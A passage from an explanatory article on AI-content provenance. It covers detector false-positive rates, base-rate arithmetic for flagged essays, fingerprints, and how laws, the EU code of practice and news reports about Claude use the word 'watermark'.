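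Designers can calculate a watermark test's false positive rate in advance, but not a post-hoc detector's. People also use words that are typical of AI text, such as "quietly", and how often they do depends on who they are and what they are writing about. Developers therefore have to measure the detector's false positive rate on a sample of human texts, and the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

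Sample size matters too. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. That is an excellent result, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 200.

OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, because it was not accurate enough. Detectors have improved greatly since then. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose in 94 to 95 percent of texts. In a test on 9,687 human documents, they almost never mistook human writing for AI writing. On the types of text that allowed a comparison, they scored 98 to 99 percent, and the detector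 Pangram 4.1 scored 98 percent. The comparison left out AI prose based on a person's ideas, because Pangram defines AI-edited text differently.

Mixed authorship causes other problems too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any accusation of AI use had to be false. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled these essays "AI", but also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is therefore using a much less reliable test than one that counts only confident "AI" labels.

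Real publications are also harder to judge than test collections. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. One of the two must have been wrong each time, but the comparison cannot show which. Such disagreements would be rare if both detectors were as accurate as advertised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records advertised accuracies of 99.98 percent for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76 percent for GPTZero.

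For images and video, Young and colleagues estimate that companies' private detectors are right about 95 percent of the time when the content comes from a generator they were built to recognize and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite tests of off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult collections, in which more than 30 percent of the pictures flagged as AI were real. Under deliberate attack, some detectors have caught fewer than 30 percent of fakes.

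### How many flagged essays are human?

The chance that a particular accusation is correct depends on both the detector's accuracy and the proportion of the texts that are AI-written.

In a hypothetical example, a university receives 1,000 essays written by AI and 9,000 written by students. Its detector catches 80 percent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of the student essays.

- The detector correctly flags 800 AI essays and misses 200.
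- It wrongly flags 180 of the 9,000 human essays.
- It flags 980 essays in total, and 180 of these, or 18 percent, are human.

The detector classifies 9,620 of the 10,000 essays correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96 percent. But nearly one in five of the accused students would be innocent. If AI had written only 100 of the essays, the same detector would flag 80 of them along with 198 human essays, and 71 percent of the accusations would be false.

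The same arithmetic applies to watermark tests, but their false positive rates can be far lower. At the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use for green words, the rate is 3 in 100,000, so the expected number of wrongly flagged essays among the 9,000 is 0.27.

### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and compares with codes in a database. A simple version for pictures shrinks the image to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Compressing the picture changes few or none of these bits, so the software can still find a close match. The hash in a C2PA manifest, by contrast, is meant to change whenever the content changes at all.

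An AI company can also log everything its system generates and search the log for a suspicious picture. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) calls a database of all AI-generated images the most straightforward way to find out where a picture came from. But companies do not share their storage, the database would become enormous, and it would contain users' private pictures. Storing fingerprints instead of pictures eases the privacy problem.

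A match shows only that the database contains the same item or a similar one. The meaning of a match depends on the database, since platforms also use fingerprints to find known terrorist material and images of abuse. Different pictures sometimes produce the same code, and attackers can cause this deliberately, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. A genuine photograph may also match an entry in a log if someone gave it to an AI tool and got back a near copy.

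In the 1990s, a "fingerprint" was a watermark unique to each customer's copy. A fingerprint in the current sense adds nothing to the content, and identical copies share the same one. If a film studio said in 1999 that it fingerprinted its films, it probably meant that it could trace a leaked copy to a customer. Today it would more likely mean that it can recognise its films when they appear online. Researchers also use the word for ways to identify an AI model by its existing behaviour.

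### The mechanisms compared

| | Output watermark | Model watermark | Signed metadata | Post-hoc detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the signal is** | In the words, pixels or sound | In the model's weights or its answers to secret inputs | In a record attached to the file | No added signal; the tool judges ordinary features |
| **Who must cooperate** | The AI provider | The model's owner, before anyone copies the model | The maker of the camera or software, and the platforms that pass the file on | Nobody |
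| **Who can check** | Usually the provider and those it gives access to | The key holder, if able to read the weights or query the model | Anyone with compatible software | Anyone with access to a detector |
| **What a hit shows** | The provider's system probably helped make the content | The suspect model probably derives from the owner's | The signer made the statements, and the file and record still match | The content resembles AI output |
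| **What no result shows** | Very little: the content may be human, from an unmarked system, or too short or heavily edited | Very little: the model may be unrelated, or training may have damaged the mark | Very little: the file may never have had a record, or may have lost it | The content does not closely resemble the AI output that the tool knows |
| **How it commonly fails** | Paraphrasing; too few free choices of words | Further training; leaked triggers | Lost metadata; false statements; misused keys | Unfamiliar AI models; mixed authorship; human work unlike the test sample |

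## Reading laws and announcements that say "watermark"

Laws and announcements often use the word "watermark" without explaining the mechanism. A reader can usually identify it by asking four questions:

1. What carries the mark? A mark in a text, picture or recording concerns where that item came from. A mark in a model's weights usually concerns who owns the model.
2. Where is the signal? "Pixels" and "choice of words" point to an output watermark, "signed" and "attached" to metadata, and "clear and conspicuous" to a visible notice. "Embedded" settles little, because people also use it for metadata stored inside a file.
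3. Who can check it? If anyone can, the mark is probably visible or in signed metadata. If the provider decides who may use the detector, it is probably an output watermark.
4. What does the text require, and of whom? A technique may be compulsory or only one acceptable example, and the duty may fall on the AI company or on whoever publishes the content.

### Claude's text and Claude's files

In its statement of 14 August 2026, Anthropic distinguished between a watermark in Claude's text, a C2PA credential on files, and detection software such as Pangram. The watermark stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it, but a screenshot of a picture does not include the picture's credential.

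The two marks also differ in who can check them. According to Anthropic's help page, its checker for files is free and public, while its text detector is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and businesses that need to check their own Claude output can apply to use the detector. A student accused of using Claude therefore can't simply use it, though the university might be able to.

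Neither mark identifies the user. Anthropic introduced the text watermark to comply with the EU AI Act but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. A watermark in text generated in Canada therefore does not mean that Canadian law requires one.

Some press reports were less careful with the word. Two days before the statement, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* first reported that Anthropic would add "watermarks" to text and files, but later listed text watermarks and file metadata separately. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images* also applied the word to both text and images, although the line beneath it said that watermarking image pixels was "notably absent". Someone who saw only the headline might look for a hidden signal in a picture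 from Claude, find none, and wrongly conclude that Claude had not made it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) avoided the problem by describing C2PA as a different approach for images.

The first two reports came out before Anthropic called the file label "very different from a watermark". Anthropic's own usage is also inconsistent. A later version of its help page has a table headed "Which Claude models support watermarking", and one of the table's three columns is for Content Credentials.

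### How legislators use the word

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 US and EU policy documents from January 2022 to January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws, and only seven had been enacted. Two researchers labelled passages by theme. They worked out the labels on 31 documents, reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, and then labelled the rest independently.

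Nine of the 43 bills and laws use "watermark" in describing the technology they call for. Five of them do not define it. Two bills define it in ways that conflict:

- Vermont's H 710 defines a watermark as information embedded in digital content that is reasonably difficult to remove and lets a consumer find out whether the content is synthetic.
- Pennsylvania's H 2660 defines it as a mark placed on an AI-generated image, simulation or video. Other provisions require the mark to cover 30 percent of the content with at least 50 percent opacity, which implies a visible watermark. The bill also applies to AI-generated text, which its definition leaves out.

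A hidden signal could satisfy Vermont's definition but would not meet Pennsylvania's requirements. The other two texts, the EU AI Act and California's AB 3211, mention watermarks only as one example of a wider class.

Fábrega and colleagues searched bill trackers and official websites for keywords, and most of the documents they found came from the United States. Their counts therefore describe what legislators proposed in those three years, and most of the proposals failed.

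Specialists also use the word inconsistently. Fábrega and colleagues reserve "watermarking" for detectable patterns in the content itself, whether or not people can see them. Yet one of their headings is "Metadata watermarks and C2PA", and they use "metadata watermarks" again when discussing a California law.

### Three official texts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" in order to verify their authenticity or provenance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people may still quote the definition.

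The words "outputs created by AI" rule out a mark in a model's weights. "Difficult to remove" fits a hidden signal much better than metadata, which a screenshot removes, though "typically" allows exceptions. The definition does not require the mark to be invisible, so a logo across a picture could qualify, even though Hartung and Kutter had excluded such marks in 1999. The order asked federal agencies to study and give guidance on labelling AI content, but it did not require AI companies to watermark their output.

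Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", but it does not contain the word "watermark". The word appears in recital 133, part of the Act's introductory explanation, which lists watermarks as one possible technique, along with metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logging and fingerprints. A recital helps people interpret a law but does not create duties of its own.

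The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a mark is machine-readable if software can easily identify, recognise and extract it without human help. A visible logo may be a useful addition to such a mark but does not replace it. The provider must also make a means of detection available, because marking alone does not satisfy the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

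A separate provision, Article 50(4), covers notices that people can see or hear. It requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to disclose deepfakes and some published texts. A report that the EU requires "visible watermarks" may be about this duty.

California's SB 942, enacted in 2024, distinguishes "manifest" disclosures, which a person can easily perceive, understand or recognise, from "latent" disclosures, which are present but not manifest. Providers must include a latent disclosure and let users add a manifest one. These duties cover images, video and audio, but not text.

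According to Fábrega and colleagues, either a hidden watermark or metadata could serve as a latent disclosure. The law requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, which favours a signal in the pixels. The disclosure must also contain a list of details, including when the content was made, and metadata has more room for those. The provider must also offer a public detection tool, and each violation can cost $5,000.

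### What the EU code asks for

The EU published a more specific text in June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues). Signing it is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's web page of the same title, the code adds no obligations beyond the Act. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by mid-August.

For images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, signatories generally commit to two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, has nowhere to put metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional and not sufficient on their own. Signatories may use another technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it works at least as well.

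A company that has not signed the code can therefore meet the Act's requirements in another way. The claim "EU law requires AI companies to watermark their output" is accurate only if "watermark" means any machine-readable mark. The commitment to watermark in the narrower sense comes from the code.

Anthropic has signed the code, but its statement and help page describe only signed metadata for Claude's image files. They do not explain why there is no watermark in the pixels or whether Anthropic relies on the provision for alternative techniques.

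The code's glossary uses "marking" for the broad sense and "watermark" for the narrow one. It defines a watermark as an imperceptible mark that survives alterations and is part of the content's pixels, sound samples or other data. The mark is "not auxiliary metadata", which excludes a C2PA credential. Some of the code's other terms are easy to misunderstand. "Model watermarking" means adding a watermark while the system generates its output, so the term refers to an output watermark and has nothing to do with who owns the model. "Post-hoc watermarking" means adding the mark afterwards. The code's term for what Pangram does is "forensic detection".

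The table compares what each term covers. The entries for the executive order and the Vermont bill are interpretations of their wording, and no court has settled what that wording means.

| Text and term | Hidden signal in the content | Signed metadata | Visible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110: "watermarking"** | Yes | Doubtful, because it is easy to remove | Possibly |
| **Vermont H 710: "watermark"** | Yes, if consumers can check it | Doubtful, for the same reason | Possibly |
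| **Pennsylvania H 2660: "watermark"** | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes |
| **California SB 942: "latent disclosure"** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **EU AI Act: machine-readable marking** | Yes | Yes | Only as an addition |
| **EU code: "watermark"** | Yes | No | No |

### After the December deadline

Article 50(2) has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. On that day, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the end of the grace period under the heading "Watermarking Obligations" and then quoted the Act's broader wording. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit.

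Anthropic's help page shows part of the change. One version has a single tick each for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, apparently for file credentials. Another version, which seems to be later, lists text watermarks for all four and for Opus 3. Unmarked text from one of these models may predate the change.

By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. One option in the code is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use. The signpost may be an imperceptible mark in the content, so a picture could contain two hidden marks, one showing its origin and the other showing where to have it checked.

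### Why the meanings merge

The best-documented cause is how legislators draft laws. Fábrega and colleagues classed 38 of the 43 bills and laws they studied as broad about which techniques are acceptable. Legislators often aim for "technology neutrality", because a law that names one technique may soon be out of date. This can produce a list of techniques like the one in recital 133, and someone summarising the list may keep only the most familiar item.

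Products also combine techniques. The EU code calls for two layers, Anthropic introduced its two marks together, and C2PA can use a watermark to find lost metadata. This probably leads people to use one name for the whole package, as Axios did in its opening sentence, though this is an inference.

The techniques also share an aim, which the Commission's guidelines describe as helping people distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Fábrega and colleagues group the techniques together as "content transparency mechanisms". A reader who only wants to know whether AI made a picture may not care which technique was used. This too is a plausible explanation for the merged meanings, but there is no direct evidence for it.

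The most speculative cause is that the word is familiar. Most people have seen a watermark in a banknote, while "machine-readable marking" would be awkward in a headline. Fábrega and colleagues studied documents without interviewing their writers, so their research cannot show why anyone chose the word.

### Benefits and costs of a broad term

A law that uses a broad term can still apply after the technology changes. Fábrega and colleagues think it is generally unwise to write specific technologies into law, and were pleased to find that no bill in their collection did so except as an example. Different media also need different techniques. A rule that allowed only metadata would not cover answers in a chat window, and one that allowed only hidden watermarks would not cover very short texts. The public can also remember one word for everything that identifies AI content more easily than five.

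Laws can allow this flexibility without broadening the meaning of "watermark". The AI Act uses the phrase "marked in a machine-readable format", and SB 942 uses "latent disclosure".

Vague wording can make a duty impossible to fulfil. Fourteen of the bills and laws require providers to add disclosures, and Fábrega and colleagues found that all of them state the requirement broadly, as if every output could carry one. Their example is a request for a single vowel, which has only five possible answers and so leaves almost no room for a hidden watermark. A printed notice could still accompany the answer, and one federal bill, HR 3831, would require a sentence stating that AI generated the output. Whether a provider can comply therefore depends on which kind of mark the law requires. The European Commission deals with the problem by treating single words, captions and source code as outside Article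 50(2).

Another problem arises when a law requires more information than the mark can hold. Eight bills require details of the AI tool, and four require details such as the date and time of creation. Metadata can easily store these, but a text watermark can usually hold only a few bits. Three bits can distinguish eight messages. Recording the minute of creation within a ten-year period takes 23 bits, because ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes. Image watermarks can hold more, and the one that Nemecek and colleagues tested held 256 bits. SB 942 avoids the hardest case by excluding text from its marking requirements.

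Legislators who have a visible mark in mind may also forget about detection, because people can read a visible notice without any tools. A hidden mark is useless without a detector. Yet of the 14 bills and laws that require some form of imperceptible disclosure, only SB 942 and AB 3211 mention how anyone would detect it, according to Fábrega and colleagues. The other 12, read literally, would accept a watermark that nobody could detect.

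Seven bills ban removing marks, and these bans have a similar problem. People usually cover up a visible label deliberately, but they can damage a hidden mark by accident when they compress a picture or tidy the spaces in a text. Only Ohio's S 217 limits the ban to people who intend to conceal that AI made the content. Fábrega and colleagues warn that the other six could criminalize ordinary users and researchers who test how robust watermarks are.

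The definition also affects statistics. Nemecek and colleagues cite a figure of 38 percent for the share of image generators with adequate watermarking. It comes from a survey of 50 widely used generators by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), who assessed them against the AI Act. The Act also accepts other forms of marking, so 38 percent is not necessarily the share that hide a signal in the pixels.

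The share of generators that use watermarks depends on what counts as a watermark. Suppose a survey of 50 generators finds that 10 hide a signal in the pixels, 6 others only attach signed metadata, and another 4 only add a visible logo. Under the EU code's definition, 20 percent of the generators use watermarks. The figure is 32 percent if metadata counts, and 40 percent if logos count as well.
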